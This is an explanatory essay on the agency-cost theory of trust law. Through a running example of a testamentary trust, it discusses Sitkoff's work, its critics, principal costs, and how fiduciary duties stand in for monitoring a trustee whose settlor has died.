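# The agency-cost theory of trust law and the oversight of fiduciaries whose principal is gone

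## What is a trust, and what are agency costs?

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one person holds and manages property for the benefit of another. English families once used trusts mainly to keep land in the family. Today the typical trust holds investments, and a bank or trust company often manages it for a fee. A trust can outlast its creator by decades, during which the creator cannot check the manager's work, explain unclear wording in the trust document, or dismiss a manager who has grown careless.

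Sitkoff (2004), in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*, proposed reading much of trust law as a response to the principal's absence. He drew on the economics of corporations, which shareholders own but other people run. Scholars have worried since at least the 1930s about how to keep those managers diligent. On this view, hiring someone to act for you costs more than the fee. Sitkoff argued that trust law should keep the extra cost as low as the creator's instructions allow, and that its traditional rules mostly do.

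### The three roles

The settlor creates a trust and writes its terms. The trustee, who may be an individual or a firm, holds and manages the property under a legal duty to the beneficiaries. The usual American definitions come from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model statute that state-appointed lawyers drafted for legislatures to enact. Under these broad definitions, a settlor may create the trust by will, and a beneficiary may be unborn or have an interest that lies in the future or depends on an event that may never happen. Most of the Code's rules are defaults that the settlor can override in the terms of the trust, but a few are mandatory, including the trustee's duty to act in good faith.

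According to the ACTEC Foundation's *The Uniform Trust Code Turns 25*, 36 states and other jurisdictions had adopted some version of the Code by 2022. Oklahoma's version took effect on November 1, 2025. Swain notes in *What Trustees Need To Know About Oklahoma’s New Trust Code* that it applies to existing trusts, so a trustee there may now owe duties that did not exist or were not clearly defined when the settlor signed the trust.

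Suppose Ada's will leaves $1,000,000 in trust, with a bank as trustee. The bank must pay the income to her son Ben until he dies, then give whatever is left (the "remainder") to her granddaughter Cleo.

If Ada had given Ben the money outright, he would have made the decisions and lived with the results. Under the trust, the bank decides whether to hold shares or bonds, when to sell, and whom to ask for advice, while Ben and Cleo get the proceeds. Sitkoff, following a standard treatise, says that a trust separates the benefits of ownership from its burdens. This separation also applies to outsiders, so although the bank has legal title to the fund, its own creditors could not take Ada's million if the bank became insolvent.

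Economists call Ben and Cleo residual claimants because they receive what is left after the people with fixed claims have taken theirs. They therefore bear the gain or loss from the bank's management. If the bank charges a flat $10,000 a year and loses a fifth of the fund on a foolish investment, Ben and Cleo lose $200,000 and the bank loses nothing. A percentage fee would give the bank only a small stake in the outcome. This is true of family trusts like Ada's, but in many commercial trusts the beneficiaries are investors with something close to a loan, and any surplus goes back to the settlor.

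### Revocable, irrevocable and testamentary trusts

Ada's trust is testamentary, meaning that her will creates it, so she is dead before the bank makes its first decision. If she had instead set up a trust during her life, it would matter whether she could revoke it. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a trust is revocable if the settlor can revoke it without the consent of the trustee or of anyone whose interest is adverse to hers; otherwise it is irrevocable. The Code makes a trust revocable unless its terms provide otherwise, and its drafters treated the revocable trust as the functional equivalent of a will.

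A settlor with a revocable trust is well placed to supervise the trustee, because she can take the money back if she dislikes what the trustee is doing. That helps to explain why statutes in many states restrict the beneficiaries' right to sue while she is alive. But her power to revoke does not deter breaches she never hears about. McCouch (2018), in *Revocable Trusts and Fiduciary Accountability*, reads those statutes narrowly. He argues that beneficiaries can still hold a trustee to account for breaches during the settlor's lifetime if the settlor neither knew of them nor approved them, and he finds support in the case law.

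Once the settlor of a revocable trust dies, her power to revoke ends and the trust presents the same difficulty as Ada's. An irrevocable trust made during life is the odd case because the settlor may be alive, alert and unhappy with the trustee, but have given up the means to intervene.

### Why a trustee's work is hard to check

In economics Ada's arrangement is an example of an agency problem. Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, explains that such a problem arises whenever one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to take discretionary actions that affect the principal's welfare and that the principal can observe only imperfectly. The words carry no legal meaning here. A principal in this sense is simply someone whose welfare depends on another's choices, with or without any right to give orders. (Whether the bank's principal is Ada or her family is a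 harder matter.)

Ada cannot write instructions for everything. She will fail to foresee some events, and for others the drafting would cost more than it was worth. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. She could reduce the gaps by limiting the bank's discretion, say by ordering it to hold only government bonds. That would protect Ben and Cleo from a reckless trustee, but it would also stop a good trustee from using the skill she was paying for. If inflation rose sharply, the bank could not switch to other investments.

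The rest of the problem is hidden action, also known as moral hazard, which is conduct by the agent that the principal cannot observe or reliably infer from results. Suppose the fund loses 8% in a year. The market may have fallen, or nobody at the bank may have looked at the account all year. Ben cannot tell which from the loss alone, because investment returns depend on more than the bank's effort. Watching the bank more closely may not help him much either, because people often hire an agent for skill they lack, and without that skill they are poor judges of the work.

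### Agency costs and the broker's $10

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, supplied the definition of agency costs that legal scholars still use:

agency costs = monitoring expenditures by the principal + bonding expenditures by the agent + residual loss

Monitoring covers whatever the principal spends to keep the agent's behavior in bounds, whether by watching the agent or through budget limits, pay policies and operating rules. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct, or to guarantee compensation if the conduct turns out bad. The residual loss is the dollar value of the harm the principal still suffers because, despite that spending, the agent's decisions are not the ones that would have served the principal best. In Ada's trust, Ben might pay an accountant to review the bank's reports (monitoring), the bank might pay for an outside audit to reassure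 him (bonding), and the fund might still earn a little less than it would have under someone who cared about it as much as Ben and Cleo do (residual loss).

Because agency costs are defined as a sum, eliminating one term can increase the total. A trust in which nothing goes wrong may still be very expensive if half its income goes to auditors. Jensen and Meckling were writing about company managers and shareholders, but they held that the problem was general, and listed universities, unions, government bureaus and the real estate market among the places it occurs.

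A standard example, which Sitkoff borrows from the corporate-law scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, is a broker selling a house on a 5% commission. Another $10 of effort, say an evening of phone calls, would raise the sale price by $100. The broker would receive only $5 of that and end up $5 worse off, so the broker does not make the calls.

Sitkoff counts the $100 price increase lost through the broker's evening off as residual loss. This overstates the net loss, because getting the $100 would have taken $10 worth of the broker's effort. The owner and broker together are $90 worse off. The owner alone loses $95, having saved the $5 commission, and the broker is $5 better off for having stayed at home. Jensen and Meckling's wording, which refers to the principal's own welfare, seems to fit the $95 figure best. The differences matter when judging a remedy. A safeguard that cost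 $95 to run would appear worthwhile against a loss of $100, but it would leave the owner and broker together $5 worse off than doing nothing.

With full information, the owner and the broker would agree on an extra payment for the calls, since any amount between $5 and $95 would leave both better off. The deal fails because the owner cannot tell whether the broker made the calls.

A higher commission helps up to a point. At 15%, the broker earns $15 from the extra $100 and makes the effort. But if the effort needed for the same $100 costs $20, the broker again won't make it. In general, an agent who keeps a share *s* of any gain *g* will make an effort costing *e* only if *s* × *g* is greater than *e*, whereas the effort is worth making whenever *g* is greater than *e*. The agent therefore skips efforts that cost between *s* × *g* and *g*, even though they are worth making. This gap closes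 completely only when *s* equals 1, meaning that the broker owns the house. Selling every house to the broker first is seldom practical. As Sitkoff notes, few brokers could bear the risk, and the seller would still depend on the broker's honesty about what the house was worth.

Ada could do something similar with part of her money by buying Ben an annuity. The insurer would promise him a fixed income and keep whatever it earned above that, so it would have good reason to invest carefully. But Ben would depend on the insurer staying solvent, since an insurer, unlike a trustee, does not have to keep the money separate from its own. And nobody would have discretion to respond if his needs changed.

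Ada also lacks a warning that company founders get. A founder who sells shares in a badly governed company receives less for them, because buyers allow for the agency costs they expect to bear. Nobody buys a place as a beneficiary of Ada's trust, so the only price is the trustee's fee, which Sitkoff describes as a weak and ambiguous signal of the arrangement's quality. Ada could therefore sign poor terms without ever finding out.

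### When the principal dies or can no longer supervise

Lawyers use the word "agent" more narrowly than economists do. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which sets out the general American rules, defines agency as a relationship in which one person acts on another's behalf and under the other's control, with the consent of both. The agent must obey the principal's lawful instructions. The principal can ordinarily revoke the agent's authority at any time by telling the agent, even if they had agreed otherwise. The main exceptions are powers that protect the holder's own interest, such as a lender's. The authority also ends, without anyone revoking it, if circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer consent.

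All of this assumes that the principal is still there. Sitkoff observes that when there is a continuing principal, the agent can ask what an instruction means and the principal can monitor the agent. So it makes sense that the principal's death ends the agent's actual authority once the agent has notice of it. If Ada had merely hired the bank as her agent to look after an investment account, the bank would have had to stop when it learned of her death, and the money would have passed to her estate.

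An agency ends when either party dies, but a trust can outlast the settlor and any number of trustees. The bank's job starts when Ada dies. If the bank later resigns or fails, the trust continues under a successor, who must generally honor the contracts the bank made for the trust. However, the bank cannot ask Ada what she meant if her wording turns out to be ambiguous.

A durable power of attorney falls between an ordinary agency and a trust. A power of attorney is a document that authorizes an agent to act for a principal, often over all the principal's finances. An agent's authority ordinarily ends once the agent has notice that the principal has died or permanently lost mental capacity, but a written instrument can keep it in force through incapacity. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) calls a power durable if the principal's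 incapacity does not terminate it, and makes durability the default. An earlier model act had the opposite default, which the drafters reversed because they believed most people want a durable power as protection against guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to take over.

Under the 2006 act, incapacity includes not only dementia or a coma but also being missing, in prison, or outside the United States and unable to return. How long ago the principal signed the document does not affect the agent's authority, unless the document provides otherwise.

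The drafters explain in their commentary that the act imposes minimum duties because the agent will probably be acting at times when the principal cannot monitor the agent's conduct. The agent has powers that could drain the principal's property or upset an estate plan only if the document expressly grants them. The act also lists people who may ask a court to review the agent's conduct, and if a court appoints a conservator to manage the principal's property, the agent must answer to the conservator as well. In a survey of lawyers that preceded the act, with 371 responses from 44 jurisdictions, more than 70% favored safeguards against abuse by the agent.

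Imagine that Ada had a stroke five years before her death, and that Ben paid her bills under a durable power of attorney. The money was still hers. She might have recovered and revoked the power, and until then a court could have learned a good deal about what she wanted from how she had lived. But she could not read a bank statement, and Ben stood to benefit from whatever he did not spend on her care. His authority ended when she died, except for anything he did in good faith before he learned of her death. Ada needed a trustee to manage the million dollars after that, for the rest of Ben's life.

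## Whose agent is the trustee once the settlor has died?

Ada wanted her million dollars handled in a particular way, and the results affect Ben and Cleo. The bank could fail Ada or her family, and pleasing one could mean failing the other. In a textbook on business organizations, William Allen and Reinier Kraakman asked who should count as the principal if we compare a trustee to an agent. Sitkoff describes his 2004 article as a long answer to their question. He thinks the trustee has two principals, the settlor and the beneficiaries, and that the settlor takes priority even after her death.

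### Two principals, in order

Most of a large company's agency costs come from one relationship, between shareholders and managers. Sitkoff lists ten relationships in an ordinary trust, including those with various creditors and with any specialists the trustee hires, but he thinks two dominate.

The bank's relationship with the beneficiaries raises the usual problem of someone managing other people's money. Its relationship with Ada raises what Sitkoff calls the temporal agency problem, the risk that a trustee will drift from the settlor's original wishes over time. Suppose that Ben, at fifty, asks the bank to break up the fund and divide it between him and Cleo, and Cleo is delighted. If the bank agreed, no living person would complain, but Ada's plan to give Ben an income for life would fail.

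The longer a trust lasts, the more room the trustee has to drift from the settlor's wishes. The Rule Against Perpetuities traditionally limited how far into the future an owner could tie up property. In *The Limitations of an Economic Agency Cost Theory of Trust Law*, Tritt (2011) counted nineteen states and the District of Columbia that had abolished the rule for private trusts or severely cut it back.

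When the two relationships conflict, Sitkoff wants the trustee to do as well as it can for the beneficiaries within the limits that the settlor set in advance. His advice to lawmakers has the same structure. They should minimize the agency costs that come from giving the management to the trustee and the residual claim to the beneficiaries, but only as far as the settlor's instructions allow. He left a formal model to later work. One way to write the rule is:

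minimize *M*(*r*) + *B*(*r*) + *L*(*r*), choosing *r* from *R*(*s*)

Here *r* is a set of legal rules for the trustee, and *M*, *B* and *L* are the monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss under those rules. The settlor's instructions are *s*, and *R*(*s*) contains only the sets of rules compatible with them.

Suppose agency costs would be $30,000 a year if lawmakers did nothing, and $12,000 with annual reports and a right to sue. If lawmakers instead let Ben and Cleo withdraw the money whenever the bank displeased them, the threat of withdrawal would hold agency costs to $5,000. The right to withdraw is the cheapest option, but it falls outside *R*(*s*) because Ben could use it to take capital that Ada never meant him to have. Under Sitkoff's rule, lawmakers would therefore choose the reports and the right to sue.

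The trustee's task is to choose the course of action *a* that maximizes *W*(*a*), the beneficiaries' combined welfare, from *A*(*s*), the set of actions Ada's terms permit. Corporate law can assume that shareholders all want profit, but Ben wants high interest payments now and Cleo wants the fund to grow. The bank cannot maximize their combined welfare until someone decides how to weigh Ben's interests against Cleo's. The law leaves most of that decision to the trustee, who has a duty to be impartial.

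In a footnote, Sitkoff says the goal is to maximize the settlor's expected utility, which he assumes depends on her own, possibly paternalistic, view of what is good for the beneficiaries. Ada may believe that Ben is better off with a modest income for life than with a large sum at thirty. In this model, only Ada's opinion counts, though Ben may disagree.

### Why the trustee cannot buy the fund

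A broker who owns the house will make every effort worth making. The equivalent solution for a trust would be for Ben and Cleo to sell their interests to the bank. Suppose those interests are worth $950,000 with the bank's ordinary care, and another $10,000 of effort would raise their value to $1,000,000. As owner, the bank would make the effort, so it could afford to pay up to $990,000. Any price between $950,000 and $990,000 would leave the bank, Ben and Cleo better off.

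The sale would also move the risk to the party better able to bear it, if the bank is less risk-averse than the family. A bank can usually spread its losses over many investments, while Ben may have little besides this one. According to textbook economics, the sale therefore makes sense on both counts.

But Ada chose a trust when she could have given her family cash, and a sale would undo that choice by putting a lump sum in Ben's hands. Sitkoff concludes that the law can offer at best a second-best solution to the problem between trustee and beneficiaries. He means second best from the beneficiaries' point of view once the trust is running, though Ada wanted the arrangement without the sale when she signed.

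### Two separate claims

So far this is a normative claim about what trust law ought to do. Sitkoff also makes the positive claim that traditional trust doctrine already does it. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. A reformer might share his goal but think the courts have pursued it badly, while a historian might agree that the old rules limited agency costs but see no reason to keep them.

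Sitkoff limits the positive claim to traditional doctrines. He thinks that explaining newer developments, such as the abolition of the Rule Against Perpetuities, also requires considering politics and how states compete for trust business. Jonathan Macey had earlier argued that judge-made trust rules do not promote efficiency. Sitkoff calls the disagreement superficial because he attributes the trend toward efficiency to both court decisions and statutes.

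The positive claim is rather easy to satisfy, because a defender of the theory can explain a great many doctrines in one of two ways. A rule that helps the beneficiaries control the trustee reduces agency costs, and a rule that hampers them may protect the settlor's instructions. The claim still has content, because a legal system could put the beneficiaries first, and Sitkoff thinks England's does. But a good fit with American doctrine is weaker evidence for this theory than it would be for one that ruled out more.

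### Contract, property and the trustee's creditors

Sitkoff identifies A. I. Ogus's *The Trust as Governance Structure* (1986) as the main earlier attempt to analyze trusts systematically in terms of agency costs. Ogus complained that the law-and-economics movement had neglected trusts. He also noted that the law's ready-made terms save people the expense of writing their own.

A second source was John Langbein's *The Contractarian Basis of the Law of Trusts* (1995), which addressed a dispute more than a century old about whether trusts are part of property law or contract law. Langbein argued that the deal between settlor and trustee works just like a modern contract for the benefit of a third party. For example, if Ada paid a florist to send Cleo flowers every birthday, Cleo might be able to enforce the promise even though she took no part in negotiating it.

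Sitkoff adopted two recommendations that follow from treating the trust as a deal. Where the document is silent, the law should supply the terms that most settlors and trustees would have agreed on if they had been fully informed and able to bargain easily. Where the wording is unclear, a court should look for what the parties intended.

Contract law does not easily explain why the deal binds outsiders such as the bank's creditors, who never agreed to leave Ada's fund alone. Langbein himself called the trustee's insolvency the weak point of the contractual analysis and concluded that a trust is a hybrid of contract and property.

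In *The Functions of Trust Law* (1998), Henry Hansmann and Ugo Mattei thought this protection against outsiders was trust law's main contribution. They said trust law adds very little to contract law among settlor, trustee and beneficiary. But to shield the fund by contract alone, the bank would need every present and future lender to promise to leave Ada's money out of any claim. Trust law gets the same result through asset partitioning, which treats the trustee as if it were two legal persons, one acting for itself and the other for the beneficiaries.

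Partitioning also makes the trustee easier to monitor, because Ben and Cleo can concentrate on how the bank runs their own fund instead of having to worry about every bad loan it makes.

Sitkoff combined the two accounts. The parties to a trust can arrange matters among themselves much as they like, as in a contract, but the trust also has some of the force of property against outsiders. Companies combine the two in a similar way, so he classed trust law as organizational law and applied the economics scholars already used to study companies. He disagreed with Hansmann and Mattei's view that privately written standard forms could replace the law's default terms. He argued that such forms are useful only once courts have interpreted them, and that a form's author could not charge for that benefit because anyone can copy the form.

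The theory depends less on calling the trust an organization than this history suggests, because Ada's trust presents an agency problem whether we classify it under contract, property or company law.

### If the property belongs to the beneficiaries

Another answer is that the beneficiaries are the principal, because a trust is a gift and people do not normally go on giving orders about things they have given away. Sitkoff quotes a standard American casebook's description of English law, in which the fund is the beneficiaries' property after the settlor's death and the dead hand rules only "by the sufferance of the beneficiaries". If the beneficiaries of an English trust are all identified adults, they can end it together, but American beneficiaries generally cannot do so if that would defeat a material purpose of the settlor.

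The English approach removes much of *R*(*s*). It is meant to keep management costs low after the settlor's death, and it lets the beneficiaries judge their own welfare. This approach has merit because Ben and Cleo bear every gain and loss, know what they need, and can change their minds when circumstances change. The American rule may force them to keep paying the bank's fees even if they would be better off without those fees.

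Sitkoff replies by considering beneficiaries as a class. Owners who expect their trusts to be upheld will create more of them, and he thinks beneficiaries gain more from the additional gifts than they lose through the restrictions. He acknowledges that if people gave just as much without the restrictions, beneficiaries might be better off without them. He thinks equal giving is unlikely because a looser arrangement is an imperfect substitute for a trust, but he doesn't measure the effect.

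He also points out that American settlors can choose a permissive trust, while English settlors, at least since a 1958 statute, cannot choose a restrictive one. This argument is powerful for anyone who already believes that the settlor's choice should govern, but someone who thinks the fund now belongs to Ben and Cleo will wonder why Ada's options matter so much.

Treating the trust as property does not settle the dispute either. The American Law Institute's 1959 restatement of trust law described creating a trust as a conveyance rather than a contract, yet American courts still enforced settlors' restrictions. This was consistent because an owner can give away less than full ownership. Ada gave Ben a right to income for life on her terms, not ownership of the million dollars, and the disagreement is about how firmly those terms should bind after her death.

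### How much of Tritt's critique applies to Sitkoff?

Tritt thinks agency-cost theory turns a personal and emotional arrangement into a simple business relationship. He would rather treat trusts as a means of carrying out the settlor's wishes, as he believes the law has done for centuries. Yet he grants that Sitkoff defers to the settlor's intent, and says they both believe trust law should primarily give effect to it. He aims much of his criticism at what he calls a "thick" version of the theory, in which reducing costs becomes the guiding principle, so each objection is worth checking against what Sitkoff wrote.

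#### Who is the principal?

Tritt argues that neither the settlor nor the beneficiaries fit the role of principal. A dead settlor cannot control the trustee, and a living settlor who has made an irrevocable trust has given up control and, traditionally, the right to sue, so she cannot enforce the arrangement as a principal could. The beneficiaries can sue, but they did not hire the trustee, cannot give it orders, and may want incompatible things. Tritt thinks "stewardship" better describes what the trustee does for them.

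Part of this concerns agency in the legal sense, which Sitkoff expressly set aside. He also saw the difficulty about lawsuits, noting in a footnote that even a living settlor traditionally cannot enforce the trust and that this is why his answer had to be so long. Ben and Cleo are clearly principals in the economic sense, because the bank's hidden choices affect their wealth. Tritt himself assumes for the rest of his argument that the trustee might be their agent.

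Ada is the harder case, because a dead woman has no wealth for the bank's decisions to affect. The theory therefore has to rely on her interests when she signed. If she had expected the bank to ignore her terms, the trust would have been worth less to her, and she might not have made one. That makes sense, but it makes her a principal who will never monitor her agent or learn that it has let her down. Tritt is right that the analogy is awkward here, and that is a reason for caution in borrowing remedies from company law, where the principal can usually still vote or sell.

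#### Do settlors want only wealth?

Max Feinberg's trust, which came before the Illinois Supreme Court in 2009, disinherited any descendant who married outside the Jewish faith unless the spouse converted within a year. Tritt worries that a court using agency-cost analysis could strike out such a clause as irrational. He also imagines an environmentalist who requires her trustee to invest responsibly, knowing that the returns may be lower. He cites a survey from 2000 in which more than half of the rich American parents surveyed worried that their children would spend beyond their means. Such parents may not want to make their children as wealthy as possible.

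Sitkoff's formula has room for such people, because their wishes go into *s*. Suppose Ada had told the bank to avoid oil companies. The fund could earn $50,000 a year with no restrictions and $40,000 within her rule, but the bank is careless and earns $36,000. The full shortfall of $14,000 divides into two parts:

- $50,000 − $40,000 = $10,000, the price of Ada's instruction
- $40,000 − $36,000 = $4,000, the loss from the bank's carelessness

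Sitkoff argues that the law should try to recover the $4,000. Trying to recover the $10,000 as well would overrule Ada, which he says the law should not do.

However, Sitkoff is sometimes less firm about this than his formula suggests. He says that disregarding a settlor's express wishes may in some cases even be justified, because there is no clear price signal and settlors may know much less than the lawyers and banks they deal with. He also finds that if the settlors of modern trusts ultimately want to maximize the beneficiaries' welfare, that would support making trusts easier to change. Tritt fears that courts will attribute this broad aim to every settlor and then use it to override particular instructions. The formula does not prevent this, because a court has to decide what *s* means before it can obey it.

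#### Who made the bargain?

The beneficiaries made no bargain. As Tritt says, they receive a gift, and may not hear of it until long after the settlor has signed. He doubts that settlors and trustees bargain much either. A settlor may be dead before the trust's effects begin, whereas two companies making a contract both expect to feel its effects.

Sitkoff had conceded most of this. He wrote that beneficiaries do not normally consent in advance and that the idea of the trust as a web of contracts is "just that, a model". Readers of his drafts had objected that settlors do not haggle with trustees. He answered that people do not haggle with insurance companies either, and an insurance policy is still a contract. Customers may not haggle because the standard terms suit most of them, or because they do not understand the terms.

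Those two possibilities have very different implications, and we cannot tell from the model which is true. Tritt makes his best point here. Sitkoff cites anecdotal evidence that settlors often add terms making it easier to replace a trustee, and he treats this as a sign of what they prefer. But he suggests that settlors may leave in place the default rule against ending a trust early because their lawyers haven't told them about the alternatives. He offers this as part of a possible case for reform, not as a finding. Even so, a theorist who is free to treat a clause as evidence of preference and its absence as evidence of ignorance can read almost any terms into the imagined bargain.

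The bargain we imagine also depends on who is making it, and a default rule that suits Ada's bank may be harsh on a relative who serves unpaid. Tritt describes a brother of moderate means who names his sister as trustee for his child until the child grows up. She serves without pay, out of affection. Her interests may differ little from his, and he might not want her to face the same liability as a bank. Sitkoff mentions altruistic trustees too, but much of his argument concerns professionals managing investments.

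#### Which costs count?

Tritt objects to treating every cost of using a trust as an agency cost. He imagines mailing a friend a $100 check as a wedding present. The friend gets $100 whether the postage is 44 cents or $18.30, so the higher postage is no loss to the friend. Similarly, a settlor who chooses a trust accepts fees and some inattention. Tritt would count only what he calls slippage, the unintended losses from causes such as theft, gross negligence or disregard of the settlor's instructions.

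The comparison with postage is imperfect because the trustee's fee normally comes out of the fund, whereas postage is paid separately from the check. Tritt could fairly reply that Ada gave her family a little less than a million dollars, and that they have no grounds for complaint.

But lawmakers want to know whether a different rule would do better. Suppose Ada accepted that the bank's inattention would lose $10,000 a year, and a new reporting rule would cut this to $6,000 at a cost of $1,000. She would presumably have welcomed the extra $3,000 for her family, but we would miss this gain if we counted only losses she did not expect. Tritt's objection is sound against anyone who measures a trust's agency costs by comparing the trust with an outright gift, but it is better to compare the trust with Ada's own plan, carried out well.

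Tritt adds that careless trustees sometimes do no harm. If a trustee had put $1,000 into gold at $270 an ounce in 2000 and never thought about it again, the fund would have grown nearly fivefold by the time he was writing. The example is a good reason not to judge trustees by results, but it does not show that neglect is harmless, since the same neglect would have lost money if the price had fallen.

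#### Would settlors give up on trusts?

Tritt also predicts that the theory would drive settlors away. If beneficiaries can more easily change a trust or remove its trustee, they may join with the trustee against the settlor's plan. He illustrates this with a game in which the settlor's costs, on an arbitrary scale, are:

| | Others follow her wishes | Others ignore her wishes |
|---|---|---|
| She uses a trust | 0 | 10 |
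| She uses something else | 1 | 5 |

Tritt says the trust would cost her 5.5 on average and the alternative 2.75, which makes the choice "no choice at all". Those averages come from the prisoner's dilemma he sets out just before. The averages from his own table are 5 and 3. More importantly, a simple average assumes that others are as likely to ignore her wishes as to follow them. If they ignore them with probability *p* whichever arrangement she uses, the trust costs her 10*p* and the alternative costs 1 + 4*p*, so the trust is better whenever *p* is less than one in six. The game shows that settlors could abandon trusts if courts became very willing to override them, but it gives no reason to think that courts are near that point.

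### When the settlor gets it wrong

Tritt also complains that agency-cost analysis focuses too much on harm done by agents and neglects harm done by principals, for which he borrows the term "sharking." Beneficiaries might, for example, threaten a trustee with a baseless lawsuit to get their way.

Goshen and Squire (2017), in *Principal Costs*, built a theory of company governance around this other side of the relationship. Goshen and Squire start with the reason investors hire managers at all, which is that investors who run a business themselves make mistakes. Whoever is in control may cause losses through honest error (competence costs) or through self-interest (conflict costs). Since either investors or managers may be in control, there are four kinds of loss:

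control costs = principal competence costs + principal conflict costs + agent competence costs + agent conflict costs

If investors hand more control to managers, they reduce principal costs and increase agent costs. Taking control back does the reverse. The best division depends on the business and the people in it, so Goshen and Squire expect no single structure to suit every company. They accuse scholars who concentrate on agency costs of looking mainly at the costs of managers' conflicts of interest. They also stress that a firm with only one investor still has principal costs, because that investor can make honest mistakes.

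They were writing about companies, but Ada can make honest mistakes too. Suppose she did restrict the bank to government bonds, believing that they would always keep up with prices, and inflation then halves what Ben's income will buy. The bank has obeyed her and the agency costs may be close to zero, yet the trust is failing. Sitkoff's formula minimizes costs within *R*(*s*), so if *s* contains a mistake, the best available result may still be bad. A business owner who gave a foolish order would see the results and withdraw it, but Ada's order stays in force after her death, when she can no longer simply cancel it.

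A loss of money does not prove that Ada made a mistake. *Moving from Agency Costs and Private Benefits of Control to Principal Costs* (2024) traces the idea of principal costs back to Jensen and Meckling's account of a sole owner who takes some of the firm's value in personal comforts. The firm is worth less, but the owner may be getting what they want. Ada's rule about oil companies was like that. Her rule about bonds was different if she meant it to keep Ben comfortable, because obeying it now defeats that purpose. But she may not have recorded her purpose. A descendant of Max Feinberg might sincerely believe that the marriage clause was an error, while Feinberg might have considered it the most important sentence in the document.

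Ada could have protected herself by giving the bank discretion to depart from her rule, but the bank might misuse that discretion. Ignoring the costs of drafting and supervision, discretion is worth granting when *pH* is greater than *qD*, where *p* is the chance that the rule turns out to be a mistake, *H* is the harm from following it anyway, *q* is the chance that the bank misuses its discretion, and *D* is the damage if it does. With a 10% chance of losing $200,000 through a bad rule and a 3% chance of losing $300,000 through misuse, Ada should grant discretion, since $20,000 is more than $9,000. If the chance of a bad rule were only 2%, the expected harm from it would be $4,000, and she should keep the rule rigid.

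Time probably raises *p*, because the world grows less like the one she knew. It may also raise *q*, as the people she chose at the bank retire. Letting the family make corrections would not avoid the trade-off. Ben might call the bond rule a mistake because he wanted more income, and Cleo might do so because she wanted more growth. In Goshen and Squire's terms, that would replace one principal's honest error with a conflict between two others.

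Goshen and Squire advise lawmakers to offer a wide range of structures and, unless there is a clear market failure, to presume that each firm has chosen well. A wide range suits trusts too, since settlors differ as much as companies do, but the presumption is harder to justify because a trust has no share price from which Ada could learn that her terms are bad. That is a reason to check that a settlor understood what she was signing. Courts already do this in some cases. Sitkoff notes that they often want proof that the settlor knew about and understood a clause excusing the trustee from liability, especially if the trustee was also her lawyer. A similar check on the bond rule might have caught Ada's mistake about inflation while she could still correct it, but it would not have helped with a rule that was sensible when she signed and became harmful twenty years later.

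## How do fiduciary duties replace supervision?

The managers of a large company have reason to behave even if no shareholder sues them. Unhappy shareholders can vote against the directors or sell their shares. If many sell, the price falls, the company finds it harder to raise money, and an outsider can buy control cheaply and dismiss the managers. Ada's bank faces almost none of this pressure. In *Trust Law, Corporate Law, and Capital Market Efficiency*, Sitkoff (2003) attributed many of the differences between trust law and company law to the lack of such pressure on trustees.

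Unlike a company, which has to attract investors' money, a trust starts with its money, so the bank never has to persuade anyone to invest in Ada's trust. Ben and Cleo have no vote, and courts traditionally removed a trustee only for serious misconduct.

Beneficiaries cannot easily sell their interests either. Trust interests have no developed market, and many American trusts contain a spendthrift clause, which stops a beneficiary from selling the interest and keeps most creditors from seizing it. Settlors use these clauses to protect beneficiaries from their own extravagance, but the clauses also block sales that would create value. In Sitkoff's example, a beneficiary's income is worth $10 to the beneficiary and $15 to a buyer who is better at watching trustees and suing them. Banning the sale wastes the $5 difference. It also deprives the beneficiary of a market price that might have revealed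 bad management.

Sitkoff imagines someone offered shares they could not sell in an organization whose managers the investors cannot replace. A sensible investor would want strong legal rights against the managers before paying much for the shares. He thinks trust law gives roughly the rights such an investor would demand, and he calls fiduciary duty "something of a crude substitute for active monitoring."

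Lawsuits work better in a trust than in a large company. Suppose misconduct causes a $100,000 loss. A shareholder who owns one ten-thousandth of a company bears $10 of it and will sensibly leave the lawsuit to somebody else. Ben and Cleo bear the whole loss between them, so they have good reason to sue if they find out.

### From narrow powers to broad ones

*Trusting Trustees* (Leslie, 2005) describes how, from the thirteenth century, English landowners transferred land to a holder who was to pass it on later to someone they chose. The ordinary courts would not enforce the arrangement, so it depended on the holder's honesty. Disappointed beneficiaries began turning to the Chancellor, a royal official who could order the holder to act as conscience required, and by the mid-fifteenth century Chancellors were issuing such orders routinely.

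A trustee who merely held land needed few powers, and this protected beneficiaries. A trustee with no power to sell the farm, for example, could not sell it to a cousin at a low price. As family wealth moved from land into shares and bonds, trustees had to be able to buy and sell, so they acquired much broader powers. Sitkoff says fiduciary duty then replaced limits on those powers as the main way of controlling trustees.

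The American Law Institute's current restatement of trust law presumes that a trustee has comprehensive powers of management, but fiduciary duty governs every decision to use or not use them. The bank can therefore sell half of Ada's shares without asking anyone. If Ben and Cleo object, a court can review the sale afterward and make the bank pay if it breached its duty. Sitkoff describes the core of fiduciary duty as deterrence, meaning that the bank should behave well now because it may have to answer for its conduct later.

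Broad powers leave the beneficiaries dependent on someone discovering a bad sale and on a court being able to recognize it.

### What each duty guards against

The duty of loyalty addresses the danger that the bank will secretly enrich itself from the fund. It forbids theft and restricts transactions in which the bank has a personal stake, such as buying a building from the fund or selling the fund shares that the bank wants to get rid of.

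The duty of prudence, trust law's name for the duty of care, deals with neglect. Judges compare the trustee with a prudent person in similar circumstances, so an honest but careless trustee can still be liable. They compare professionals with prudent professionals and amateurs with prudent amateurs.

Neglect is hard to police because an 8% loss does not show whether anyone at the bank was paying attention. Courts therefore look at how the trustee reached its decisions. *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (Langbein, 2005) quotes a treatise's advice to trustees that the process may matter almost as much as the decision itself. If the bank's minutes show that its staff compared several investments and considered Ben's needs, the loss alone will not make the bank liable. Reviewing the process is a sensible response to hidden action, although a bank can also produce thorough records of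 a decision it barely considered.

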